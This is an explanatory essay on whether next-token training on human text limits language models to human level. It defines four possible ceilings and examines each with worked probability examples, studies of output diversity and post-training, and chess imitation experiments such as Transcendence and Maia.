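# Does training on human text cap a language model at human level? Four versions of the claim

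## How a language model learns from human text, and four limits that might follow

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that might come next. The large models behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude all start by training on much of what people have written. They repeatedly guess the next word, compare the guess with what the writer wrote, and adjust. Since people wrote nearly all of that text, many skeptics infer that the program can become about as good as people but no better. They mean different things by "human level", which may be the level of the ordinary writer, of the best writer, of all writers put together, or of whatever the texts contain that no writer ever noticed. Telling these apart requires some knowledge of how training works.

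### Next-token prediction

Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. During training on the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra," the model receives "The capital of Australia is" and returns a probability for every token on the list. Suppose it gives Canberra 0.7 and Sydney 0.3 (treating each name as a single token). The loss, which is the penalty that training is designed to reduce, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Here that is −ln 0.7, or about 0.36. If the model had given Canberra 0.99, the loss would have been 0.01, and if it had given Canberra 0.01, the loss would have been 4.6. An algorithm then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. The average loss over the whole body of text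 is called the cross-entropy loss.

The capital of Australia is Canberra, but some people write Sydney. Suppose that of every ten people who write "The capital of Australia is", seven continue with Canberra and three with Sydney. A model that gives Canberra a probability of 0.99 and Sydney 0.01 has a loss of almost zero on the seven and 4.6 on the three, which averages about 1.39. A model that gives them 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61, the lowest possible. So cross-entropy is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often people write each answer, errors included, and the formula has no term for whether an answer is true.

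Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, give the general result. With unlimited text, and freedom to fit any function whatever, the learner with the lowest cross-entropy is exactly a mixture of the people who wrote the text. Their version gives every writer the same weight. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, let the weights depend on the context, which is closer to how people really write:

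f(y|x) = Σᵢ g(i|x) fᵢ(y|x)

Here x is the text so far, y is a possible continuation, and Σᵢ means the sum over all writers i. The term fᵢ(y|x) is the probability that writer i, having written x, would continue with y. The weight g(i|x) is the probability that writer i wrote x, and the weights add up to one. On the left, f(y|x) is the probability that the ideal predictor assigns to y.

If every writer contributes the same amount of text, and writer i produces the context x with probability pᵢ(x), then the weight g(i|x) is pᵢ(x) divided by the sum of these probabilities over all writers. Writers who often produce sentences like x therefore get a large weight after x, and those who never do get none.

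Suppose a geography teacher completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" 95% of the time, and a holiday blogger does so 45% of the time. If the words are equally likely to come from either writer, the mixture gives Canberra a probability of 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70. If we put "Lesson 4: federal capitals" in front, and suppose that 90% of such texts come from the teacher, the probability rises to 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90. It rises only because the teacher is now more likely to be the writer, since both writers are as reliable as before. This is why a language model will answer a question about water like a hydrologist, a question about bugs like an entomologist, and also a question about astrology like an astrologer, as Cunningham (2023) remarks in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*.

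This describes an ideal model. A real model has a limited number of weights and limited training text, so it only approximates the mixture, better in some places than in others.

### From a predictor to a chatbot

The model outputs a probability for each possible next token, and a setting called temperature affects which one is picked. The software usually raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they add up to one. At T = 1 the output follows the learned probabilities, so the 0.7/0.3 model writes "Sydney" three times in ten. At T = 0.5 it does so about 16% of the time, and at T = 0.1 about twice in ten thousand. Near zero, the model almost always picks the most likely continuation. The weights are the same in every case, but a report of how good "the model" is can depend on the temperature used.

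A base model is a language model trained only on next-token prediction. It may well answer a question with another question, because its training text contains lists of questions. Post-training is any training after that stage, and some of it is still imitation. Cunningham points out that when a developer pays people to write good answers and trains the model on those answers, the model is imitating a smaller and rather particular group, who may know less about a niche subject than the people who write about it unpaid. Training on human ratings targets text that people rate highly instead of text that resembles their writing. People judge the model's own answers, and the training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely.

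Reinforcement learning on checked results moves further from imitation. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a software test, proof checker or answer key marks each one, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. A successful attempt need not resemble anything a person has written. Programs learned chess and Go through self-play, an older, related method. Cunningham does not count self-play as imitation because the program observes directly whether it has won.

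### Predicting, knowing and writing

The word "ceiling" can apply to three different things, and people often switch between them when arguing about it. The first is how well a model predicts text, which the loss measures. The second is what the model has learned, meaning the information and procedures stored in its weights. The third is how good the model's output is, as measured by an examiner's marks or a chess rating, for example.

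The task of predicting human text has no natural limit at human level, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, gives the example of a web page that lists the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. The writer only had to multiply the primes, but the predictor sees the product first and has to factor it, which nobody can do if the primes are large enough. Yudkowsky does not expect a language model to manage that either, but argues that the loss keeps falling for a predictor that outdoes the writer. *Aren't AIs only able to parrot back what humans say?*, part of the online supplement to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a more ordinary example. A doctor's report describes a patient's confusion and tremors and continues "Serum ammonia levels were found to be". The next word could be "elevated" or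 "normal", depending on the patient's blood. The doctor could copy the result from a measurement, but the predictor has to infer it from the symptoms.

Real models may not predict that well. One skeptical reader, commenting on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, saw no reason to think that existing architectures ever could at a realistic size and with a realistic amount of text. This seems right insofar as a training target that rewards superhuman prediction does not guarantee it. Another page of the supplement, *How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, likewise treats surpassing people as possible in principle but leaves open whether modern architectures and data are enough.

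What a model has learned is harder to see, and the training target is a poor guide to it. Alexander, in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, describes a study in which Anthropic researchers looked inside Claude to find out how it predicts where a line of text will break. A line break is a token, so this is next-token prediction. The researchers found that the model represents quantities such as the number of characters so far as positions along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by an operation that amounts to rotating the curves. Training the model to predict line breaks had therefore produced a way of counting characters, rather than just a table of which tokens tend to precede a break.

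A model's output also need not contain what the model has learned. Cunningham imagines a model that has learned from astronomical records a cycle that no astronomer has recognized. If the prompt is "Q: where will Venus be on June the 16th?", the most likely continuation is what an astronomer would answer, mistakes included. If the prompt is "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", the most likely continuation is what the astronomer would go on to see, and the same model can use the cycle to predict that better than the experts can. Yudkowsky similarly describes an actress who plays an error-prone person by working out in advance which errors that person would make, so the audience can learn little from the mistakes in her performance about how error-prone she is.

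A poor answer is therefore weak evidence that a model lacks the knowledge to give a good one. Predicting text well also doesn't guarantee good answers, because a model that accurately predicts a careless writer must give high probability to careless sentences.

### The four ceilings

Under the lowest of the four limits, the average-writer ceiling, a model's answers can be no better than those of the typical author in its training text. The typical author's score is easy to confuse with the score of everybody's averaged answer, but the two can differ. Suppose two people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram crate at 90 and 112. Their errors average 11 kilograms, but the average of their guesses is 101, which is off by only one and closer than either guess. If they guess 100 and 130, the averaged guess is off by 15 and the better guesser is exactly right. Cunningham warns that one cannot rank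 the averaged answer against the best person because either can be more accurate, so the averaged answer has no fixed place in the order of limits.

The next possible limit is the best-writer ceiling, which says that a model can match but not beat the most able author it learned from. The most able author is the one with the highest average score across a whole set of questions. Zhang and colleagues coined the term "transcendence" for breaking this limit. A model achieves it if its average score on the test questions is higher than that of every source of its training data.

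The pooled-knowledge ceiling is higher. A model could know everything that all authors together know, but add nothing to it. On each question it could do as well as the author who answers that question best, so one model could match the best lawyer on law and the best chemist on chemistry. An answer is in the pool if at least one author could have given it. The pool excludes conclusions that nobody has drawn, even if they follow from combining facts that different authors know. Including them would make the claim much weaker, because the model would then be adding something.

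The highest limit is the text-inference ceiling, the claim that a model can learn only what the text gives evidence for, whether or not any author knew it. In the essay *Simulators*, which a reader quotes under Yudkowsky's post, the pseudonymous writer janus puts the bound at "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", where "their" refers to everything in the data.

Each ceiling allows everything the one below it allows, provided that "what authors know" means only what they put into their writing. The condition is needed because authors know a good deal that they never write down, and a model cannot learn from text what has left no trace in text.

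An invented case illustrates the differences. A woman with weak kidneys has a disease called Tarn fever, and her rash appeared before her temperature rose. Her doctor has to decide which drug to give her, at what dose, and when to send her home. Most people who have written about Tarn fever are patients, relatives and general practitioners, and they typically recommend a painkiller at the usual dose and going home once the temperature drops. One specialist, who has treated more cases than anyone else, writes that a certain antiviral works, prescribes it at the standard dose, and discharges patients after two days without fever. A pharmacist who has never seen the disease has published a warning that people with weak kidneys should get half the standard dose of this antiviral. Several thousand hospital notes record how each patient fared, and the patients whose rash came first tend to relapse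 on the ninth day. This pattern is unknown because no one has compared the notes.

| Ceiling | Drug | Dose | Going home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average-writer | Painkiller | Usual | When the temperature drops |
| Best-writer | Antiviral | Standard, too high for her | After two days without fever |
| Pooled-knowledge | Antiviral | Half | After two days without fever |
| Text-inference | Antiviral | Half | After the ninth day has passed |

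The hospital notes adapt an example from *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026), in which doctors write up case after case of a new disease they do not understand. The doctors can easily record what happened, but a program that had to predict the next line of each note would need something like a theory of the disease.

Even the last row has a limit. If an untried drug would cure the woman in a day, but nothing in the text bears on it, no amount of skill with text will reveal it and somebody has to run a trial. A model may also fail to write what it knows. A base model whose weights carry the ninth-day pattern might still, when asked when she can go home, produce the specialist's rule, because that is what a doctor would write. A prompt laid out as a hospital note, ending in "Day nine:", would be more likely to bring out the pattern. The three lower ceilings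 concern how good a model's answers can be, while the text-inference ceiling concerns what there is to learn from the text.

All four limits, as defined here, apply to what a model can learn by imitation, that is, by predicting human text. A claim that language models still have a ceiling after further training needs a separate argument. Zhang and colleagues explicitly set post-training aside because they assume that a model's specialized knowledge already comes from the cross-entropy stage. In 2024 a reader of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* called the question of a model trained only on human text "academic", because developers had added so many other kinds of training. A proof that imitation cannot take a model past the best writer would leave open how much reinforcement learning on checked results can add. If a model with that extra training proves a new theorem, its success does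 not by itself show that imitation alone would have been enough.

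## The claim that a model is held to the level of the average writer

The lowest of these limits comes up in *The State of AI with Marc & Ben* (2024), a podcast episode by Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). About ten minutes in, according to Podchaser's transcript, Andreessen sets out an argument that people at the firm had been having. The argument is that a model trained on the internet learns to be average because average people write most of what is there. Since the average IQ is 100 by definition, the model's answers would be roughly those of someone with an IQ of 100.

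Andreessen then answers the argument. He says it may hold for the default prompt, but the training text also contains what all the really smart people have written, and a user can draw on that writing by wording the prompt differently. He says that asking for secure code produces code with fewer security holes than a plain request does. He also says that asking for graphics code as John Carmack would write it produces much better code, because he considers Carmack the best graphics programmer in the world.

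Horowitz accepts this but says a model's "limit is going to be the smartest humans". He adds that a model learns how humans have structured the world, which may differ from how the world is, and wonders whether it could find new laws of physics. That limit would come from what human text contains, whoever wrote it. A minute before the average-writer argument came up, he had also asked whether "we" are the asymptote (the level that models approach and never pass), without saying which people he meant. Within about five minutes, "human level" stood for people in general, the average writer, the smartest humans and the human way of describing things. Neither man ended up defending the average-writer ceiling.

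### A distribution is not an average

The argument wrongly assumes that a model trained on many people's answers will give their average. That would be true of a program that guesses a number and is penalized by the square of its error, since its best guess is the mean of the numbers in its data. Language models are trained with cross-entropy, which instead rewards matching how often people write each answer in a given context. If some people write that Australia's capital is Canberra and others write that it is Sydney, the model has no reason to name a place halfway between them.

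Suppose that 80% of the people who write about some topic are careless and right 40% of the time, while the other 20% are careful and right 95% of the time. If they all write equally much, and nothing in the prompt hints at who is writing, an answer drawn at temperature 1 is right 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95 = 51% of the time. This is the mean accuracy of the writers, so the argument does get something right about an unprompted sample. But the typical writer here is right only 40% of the time, and the model already does better than that. (If 80% of the writers were careful, it would do worse than the typical writer, at 84% against 95%.)

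Now put some text in front of the question that a careful writer is ten times as likely to produce as a careless one, such as a paragraph that gives a margin of error for every figure. The odds that the writer is careful were 1 to 4 and are now 10 to 4, which is a probability of about 71%. The answer is then right 0.71 × 0.95 + 0.29 × 0.40 = 79% of the time. With text that is a hundred times as likely to come from a careful writer, the figure is 93%. No context gets it past 95%, the careful writers' own accuracy. (Taking the likeliest answer, instead of drawing one at random, amounts to a vote among the writers, and a vote can beat all of them.)

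Evidence of this kind is usually measured in bits, where each bit doubles the odds. A clue that multiplies the odds by ten is worth about 3.3 bits. If there are a million possible writers, it takes about 20 bits to bring the odds on one of them to about even, since 2²⁰ is just over a million. Six independent tenfold clues would provide that much evidence.

A distinctive paragraph could supply twenty bits, but a famous name is less reliable. A prompt steers a pure predictor toward Carmack's code only to the extent that its words precede his code more often than anybody else's. Admirers write "the way John Carmack would write it" above their own code, but Carmack has little reason to. The model must also have seen enough of his code to learn how he programs. Andreessen's two examples are plausible, but he gives no measurements for either.

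Developers can also change the weighting before training starts by choosing the text. Later in the same conversation, Andreessen mentions a small Microsoft model that was reportedly competitive with much larger ones because Microsoft had trained it on a small amount of high-quality text.

So a model can write better than the average writer, and GPT-4's exam results also count against the claim that it can't. Andreessen's concession about the default prompt still holds. Most people who ask a chatbot for a story don't supply twenty bits of evidence about who should be writing it, and the stories they get may well be conventional and similar to each other.

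### How alike the default answers are

In an early experiment that bears indirectly on this claim, Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, asked people to write short stories and gave some of them story ideas from a language model. Six hundred evaluators then made 3,519 evaluations of 293 stories. They rated the stories with AI ideas as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative, but these stories also resembled each other more. We would expect this pattern if the model's ideas were decent and ordinary, but also if they were excellent, since a good idea helps most when the writer has none.

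Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how similar language models' responses are. They took 100 open-ended requests of the kind that people send to chatbots and drew 50 responses to each from more than 70 models, at temperature 1. They compared the responses with an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The similarity of two lists is close to 0 for unrelated texts and 1 for identical ones. In 79% of cases, the average similarity among one model's responses to one request was above 0.8. Responses from different models were almost as similar, averaging between 0.71 and 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models gave the same motto, word for word, when asked for one for a social media page about success and wealth.

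A good part of the similarity in these numbers comes from answering the same request. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of responses to different requests, which score between 0.1 and 0.2, although they describe this as a reference for the scale and not as a matched baseline. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) looks for a fairer comparison in the same models' responses, using pairs that answer the same request with different ideas, such as a metaphor of time as a river and one of time as a thief. These pairs have a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceed 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had reported 61% above 0.8 for same-request pairs, in a test that used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat themselves, since that share is two to three times what the fairer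 comparison gives.

Schaeffer and colleagues also counted the best-known example again. Models asked for a metaphor about time had been reported to give answers in two clusters, rivers and weavers. In the original responses they obtained, 90% use a river, 3% use weaving, and the rest form a long tail of other ideas. These answers are conventional, but people have compared time to a river since Heraclitus, and nobody knows how many of 2,150 human writers would do the same. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to find out in a small pilot but abandoned it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

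A simpler task, saying what color goes with a word, does have a human baseline. The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* reports that no model tested was as varied as the human population, even when simulating a population of different respondents. This is better evidence that models are more alike than people, though choosing colors is very different from writing stories.

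One of the prompts in Schaeffer and colleagues' experiment also partly tests Andreessen's remedy. It begins by telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery that avoids clichés. Across twelve topics and fifteen models, this prompt more than tripled one measure of how widely the embeddings spread, from 13.8 to 44.8. The effective number of distinct ideas (where 3 means as much variety as three equally common ideas) rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance, though the most common idea did become less dominant. Nobody rated the quality of the metaphors, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompt improved them or only made their wording more varied.

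### Whether imitation or post-training is responsible

If a model reproduced the distribution of human answers exactly, its answers would be as varied as people's. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, turn this into a bound. They measure sameness by the collision probability C, the chance that two answers drawn independently for the same prompt coincide. If p is the distribution of human answers and q is the model's, then

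|C(p) − C(q)| ≤ √KL(p‖q)

where KL(p‖q) is the amount by which the model's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss. In the Canberra example, where seven people in ten write Canberra and three write Sydney, two people agree with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two answers from the model that gives Canberra 0.99 agree with probability 0.98, so the gap is 0.40. That model's excess loss is 1.39 − 0.61 = 0.78, whose square root is 0.88, and the gap is within the bound. Had the excess loss been 0.01, the gap could have been at most 0.1.

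The bound is weaker for long answers because the excess loss adds up over the tokens. An excess of 0.01 per token comes to 1 over a hundred tokens, at which point the bound permits any amount of sameness. The bound still rules out the idea that good imitation inherently produces uniform answers, and the experimental results are consistent with this. Skobelev and colleagues further trained four chatbot models, by plain next-token prediction, on people's answers to three large social surveys. Three of the four started with collision probabilities of 1.6 to 2.9 times the human level, and after enough training all four were close to it. On human solutions to programming problems, some models started out too uniform and others too varied, and both kinds moved toward the human level.

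Several comparisons of base models with their post-trained versions point to post-training as the cause. West and Potts (2025), in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, asked versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 for a random whole number from 0 to 10. The base model chose fairly evenly. The post-trained versions strongly favored 7, as people do, and their choices were about ten times as far from even as the base model's, or more. At rock paper scissors, against an opponent that could see the model's probabilities, the large base model lost 15 more rounds in a hundred than it won, and Meta's own post-trained version lost 50 more than it won.

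*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) measures the loss of variety at each stage of training in Olmo 3, a family of models whose developers publish the intermediate versions. Over 15 tasks, the two fully post-trained models kept 38% and 34% of the base model's variety in meaning. The one that reasons step by step before answering lost most of its variety in the first stage, by learning to imitate worked answers from two other language models. This stage is also next-token prediction, but on two models' text instead of text from millions of authors, so by the mixture formula the result should have the variety of two authors. Models that skipped this stage and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93% on average.

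Human ratings can narrow the output in another way. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, suggest that raters prefer text that sounds familiar. They tested this on 6,874 pairs of responses that raters had marked as equally correct, and found that the response that a base model considered more probable tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. If developers train on such ratings, then among equally good answers the ideal result is

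π*(y|x) ∝ π(y|x)^γ, with γ = 1 + α/β

Here π is the base model's distribution and π* is the distribution after training. α is the strength of the raters' preference for the familiar (Zhang, Yu and colleagues estimate it at about 0.6), and β is a setting that keeps the trained model close to the base model. The effect is the same as lowering the temperature. If α and β are equal, γ is 2, which corresponds to a temperature of 0.5. If β is a tenth of α, γ is 11, and a joke that the base model tells 70% of the time appears more than 99.9% of the time after training.

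The model's weights still contain the other jokes. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that asking for five responses with their probabilities, instead of one response, increases variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

In this account, post-training takes the base model's most common answer and makes it the answer nearly every time. The random-number results fit this, because 7 is also the base model's most common choice, though by a much smaller margin. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) goes further and traces the sameness itself to the base model. Given the words "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the Llama 3.1 base model produced varied completions, including a rubber band and a worm. With "Sure! Happy to help." in front, 87% of its completions called time a river. Two other base models called time a thief in 85% and 76% of completions.

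Fortier and colleagues conclude that post-training reveals and amplifies a sameness that was already there. Their result also looks a lot like the careful-writer calculation in reverse, since a cheerful offer of help is evidence that the writer is someone who would produce a stock metaphor. That writer may be a chatbot, because recent base models were probably trained on a good deal of chatbot output, and Fortier and colleagues suspect that one of their three was. However, a list of well-worn human metaphors had a similar effect, so chatbot text can't be the whole explanation. The experiments cover metaphors on five topics in fairly small models.

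Post-training seems to cause most of the sameness that users see, and imitation mainly determines which conventional answer they get. Part of the drop in variety also removes nothing useful. Lake, Choi and Durrett, in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, argue that the apparent drop comes largely from leaving out irrelevant and unhelpful answers, and from longer answers that each cover what several base-model answers would have covered. Karouzos and colleagues tested the first explanation on tasks where answers can be marked right or wrong, and found that the result depends on the task. On one set of programming problems, most of the lost variety consisted of wrong answers. On a test of following formatting instructions, 83% of the drop remained when they counted only correct answers.

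A model's answers can also resemble one another without being mediocre. When Karouzos and colleagues prompted the Olmo models for short stories, the stories from the two fully post-trained models varied 63% less in meaning than the base model's. Yet a language model acting as judge preferred the post-trained models' stories more than 97% of the time. Someone who asks for one story is probably better off with a post-trained model, and would notice the similarity only after asking for several.

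## The claim that a model cannot beat the best writer it learned from

Horowitz stated the best-writer ceiling when he put the limit at "the smartest humans". One version of it has a proof. Zhang and colleagues define transcendence as breaking this limit, and they first show when a model cannot break it. Suppose three people answer the same yes-or-no questions and are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time. A model that imitates them perfectly in effect picks one of the three at random for each question and gives that person's answer. It is right 70% of the time, the average of the three, and an average can never be higher than the best person's score.

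To put this generally, let R(f) be the average score of anyone who answers according to the probabilities f. If there are k writers f₁ to fₖ, and f̂ is the perfect imitator, then

R(f̂) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ) ≤ maxᵢ R(fᵢ)

The first step works because an average score is linear. Someone who randomly takes half their answers from one source and half from another will, on average, score halfway between the two. A perfect imitator therefore does worse than the best writer unless all the writers score the same.

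The proof assumes that the model samples its answers at temperature 1 and that all the writers answer every question equally often. It also holds for unequal shares, as long as each writer's share is the same for every question, because the model's score is then a weighted average of the writers' scores and can't exceed the highest. The result can fail if people write mostly about what they know. Suppose a lawyer is right on 90% of legal questions and 50% of chemistry questions, and a chemist is the reverse. Each scores 70% on a test that is half law and half chemistry. If each writes 90% of the answers in their own subject, the model scores 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 86% on the test, even at temperature 1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of weighting might allow transcendence, but leave it to future work.

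The history of computer Go also seems to favor the claim. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, started from a network trained to predict the moves of strong human players. That network alone was much weaker than a top professional, and AlphaGo overtook the professionals by adding self-play and a search through possible continuations. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and beat the version that had beaten Lee. Its successor AlphaZero became superhuman at chess, shogi and Go through self-play, as McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg recount in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020).

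Self-play took these programs further than imitation had. But this is weak evidence that imitation cannot surpass the best player, because the imitating network never got close to that player's level. AlphaGo Zero also had a better network design, so the two programs differed in more than their use of human games.

### Taking the likeliest answer

The proof no longer applies if a user turns the temperature down. As the temperature approaches zero, the model puts all its probability on the answer with the highest average probability across the writers. Zhang and colleagues describe this as a majority vote.

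Even a single writer's repeated answers can serve as the votes. Suppose a woman knows the answer to every question on a four-option test, but 40% of the time she rushes and picks an option at random. She is right 60% + 10% = 70% of the time. A model that has seen her answer each question many times gives the right option a probability of 0.7 and each wrong one 0.1. At low temperature it is always right, so it scores higher than the only person it learned from, although it knows nothing that she doesn't.

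A vote can also be right when every voter is usually wrong. Suppose two writers each answer a question correctly 40% of the time. When they are wrong, one always gives answer A and the other always gives answer B. An equal mixture of the two gives the right answer a probability of 0.4 and each wrong answer 0.3. A model that has learned this mixture does no better than either writer at temperature 1, but at temperature 0.1 it is right about 90% of the time.

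These writers' mistakes are easy to remove because the writers are inconsistent. But someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia will write Sydney every time. Suppose, then, that three writers always give the same answer to a given yes-or-no question, that each is right on 70% of questions, and that their mistakes are independent. All three are right on 0.7³ = 34.3% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 44.1%. The majority vote is therefore right on 78.4%, so a model that follows it beats all three writers.

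For the writers who are right 90%, 60% and 60% of the time, the same calculation gives 79.2%, which is better than their average of 70% but well below the best writer. The two weaker writers outvote him when he is right on 14.4% of all questions, and when he is wrong on only 3.6%. For the vote to beat him, each of them would have to be right more than 75% of the time. Adding many more writers at 60% would also work, since a vote among 101 independent writers who are each right 60% of the time is right about 98% of the time. Voting is therefore more likely to beat the best writer when his lead is small and there are many other writers.

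All these gains depend on people making different mistakes. If the three writers who are each right on 70% of questions all miss the same ones, their vote is also right on only 70%. If everyone shares a misconception that affects 20% of the questions, the vote can't exceed 80%, however many writers there are. Where most people are wrong, a low temperature makes the model worse. If six writers in ten think the capital of Australia is Sydney, a model at temperature 1 is right four times in ten, and one at a temperature near zero is never right. Abreu and colleagues also require uncorrelated errors for skill denoising, one of the three kinds of transcendence they distinguish.

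Zhang and colleagues also prove that a vote can be right even when only one voter knows the answer. Imagine ten writers who each know one of ten subjects perfectly and guess evenly among four options in the rest. A model trained on all ten gives the right answer to any question a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.25 = 32.5%, and each wrong answer 22.5%. At low temperature, it is always right. But people who don't know an answer rarely guess evenly. If the nine who don't know choose one tempting wrong answer 40% of the time and each of the other options 20%, the tempting answer gets 36% and the right one gets 28%, so at low temperature the model always chooses the tempting answer.

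### The chess experiments

This works only if human mistakes are independent enough, and chess is a good place to test that because every player has a rating. When McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wrote, the average rating on Lichess, a free chess site, was 1525, and only 5% of players were rated below 1000.

Zhang and colleagues started from about a billion games that people played on Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained several models of 50 million weights each to predict the next character in the written record of a game. They trained one model only on games by players rated up to 1000, another on games by players up to 1300, and another on games by players up to 1500. The models received the moves and the result but no ratings, no picture of the board and no rules. To rate the models, they had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess engine Stockfish.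 A model that failed five times in a row to produce a legal move lost the game.

At a temperature of 0.001, the models with caps of 1000 and 1300 both played at a rating of roughly 1500. The model capped at 1000 had learned only from players rated up to 1000, so it was 450 to 500 rating points better than the best of them. At that gap, the stronger player normally scores more than 90% of the available points. This model beat its sources only at low temperature, as expected from the proof. The model with a cap of 1500 did not exceed its cap at any temperature.

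To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000-cap model had played at a temperature of 0.001 against the weakest of the three Stockfish levels. For every move, they drew 100 alternatives from the same model at temperature 1 and had Stockfish estimate the chance of winning after each. The low temperature raised this chance from 37.8% to 39.95% on average, and by more than five percentage points in some positions. The share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%. We would expect this from a vote among weak players who mostly play reasonable moves and occasionally make terrible ones, but not all in the same position.

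Zhang and colleagues point to a lack of diversity as the reason the 1500-cap model failed. They suggest that a 1000-rated player resembles a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but that the same isn't true of a 1500-rated player compared with a 2000-rated one. To check this, they measured how varied people's moves were in positions that occurred more than 100 times in a sample of games. The moves were most varied in the games capped at 1000 and least varied in those capped at 1500. Most middlegame positions occur only once, so the measurement covers mainly openings and endgames.

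The explanation is plausible, but it rests on three models. Two models with quite different caps reached about the same rating, which could also mean that a network of this size can only reach roughly 1500 without the board as input. Training a larger model on the same games would help distinguish these explanations.

Some of the gain may also come from time pressure. According to McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, players on Lichess typically have between 3 and 10 minutes for a whole game, so they make mistakes that they would avoid with more time. A model that learns from many hurried players can leave out those mistakes and so play above their ratings without understanding chess better than they do. Zhang and colleagues write that denoising is no evidence that a model could find new solutions that a human expert could not devise.

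They also tested several language models on a reading-comprehension test and found that lower temperatures improved the answers. This suggests that the mechanism works outside chess, though the test doesn't compare the models with the people whose text they learned from.

An earlier chess project had already produced the same effect unintentionally. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg wanted a program that plays like a person, so they trained AlphaZero's network design on human games instead of self-play. The result was Maia, a set of nine models that choose moves without search. Each was trained on 12 million games between players in the same 100-point rating range, according to the project's website, Maia Chess.

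In a guest post on Lichess, *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues report that Maia predicts up to 53% of people's moves, against about 43% for an open-source version of AlphaZero, and that each Maia model plays above the level it was trained on. Playing the weakest one is like playing a committee of 1100-rated players, whose individual mistakes tend to average out. Lichess has listed this model at 1582 for games with long time limits, and another Lichess page shows it at 1510 for faster ones. These ratings depend on who chooses to play against it, but a gap of about 400 points is hard to dismiss. The players in its training games all had nearly the same rating, so the gap can't come from a few much stronger players among them. These players are like the three writers at 70%, for whom voting works well.

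So the claim is false as a general rule about imitation, because a model can beat the best chess player it learned from, at least when those players are weak or middling. None of these models beat a master by learning from masters. The diversity explanation implies that this would be harder, because very good players are more likely to share the mistakes they still make.

The best source may also not be a person. *Chessformer* (2026) notes that networks trained to imitate a strong chess engine have reached grandmaster level without search. Internet text includes games between engines, so a language model that imitated all of it perfectly could play better chess than any human while still playing worse than its best source.

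### Imitating someone who never existed

Voting can select only from answers that writers already give. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, made a more ambitious argument in a March 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but not surpass it. Sutskever replied that one could ask a good enough model what a person with great insight, wisdom and capability would do. Perhaps no such person exists, he said, but the model may be able to extrapolate how they would behave.

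Patel asked where the model would get that insight, and Sutskever said it would come from the data of regular people. To predict people's words well, a model has to learn what produces them, including people's thoughts, feelings and ideas. It could then guess what someone with an unusual combination of characteristics would do. Sutskever thought this should work "not indefinitely but to a pretty decent degree".

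An ideal imitator prompted with "a person of great insight would say" might not continue with great insight, because most people who write that phrase don't have it. Asking for Carmack's code may not produce code as good as his for the same reason. However, training text determines the right prediction only for contexts it contains. Zhang and colleagues assume that every possible question appears in the training data, and a description of a writer unlike anyone in the text breaks that assumption. Their proof then doesn't apply, and what the model does depends on how it generalizes.

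Suppose that players rated 1000, 1500 and 2000 find the best move in some kind of position 20%, 40% and 60% of the time. A model that extends this linear trend will find it 80% of the time when asked to play like a 2500-rated player, even if its training data included no player that strong. A model that levels off at 60% fits the same data equally well. If no player at any of the three ratings ever finds the move, the linear trend stays at zero. This kind of extrapolation could therefore produce a player who finds familiar tactics more reliably than anyone in the data, but not one with a new idea. To produce new ideas, the model would have to learn how stronger players think and carry that thinking further, which seems to be what Sutskever has in mind.

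Zhang and colleagues mention a result that comes close to what he describes. A model called Decision Transformer learned to predict recorded runs at a task, each labeled with how well it went. When researchers prompted it for a better result than any in its training data, it could outperform the best run in that data. The labels probably matter a lot here, because they indicate which direction is better. Ordinary text doesn't come with a score for the writer's insight, although reviews, citations and corrections may provide some of the same information.

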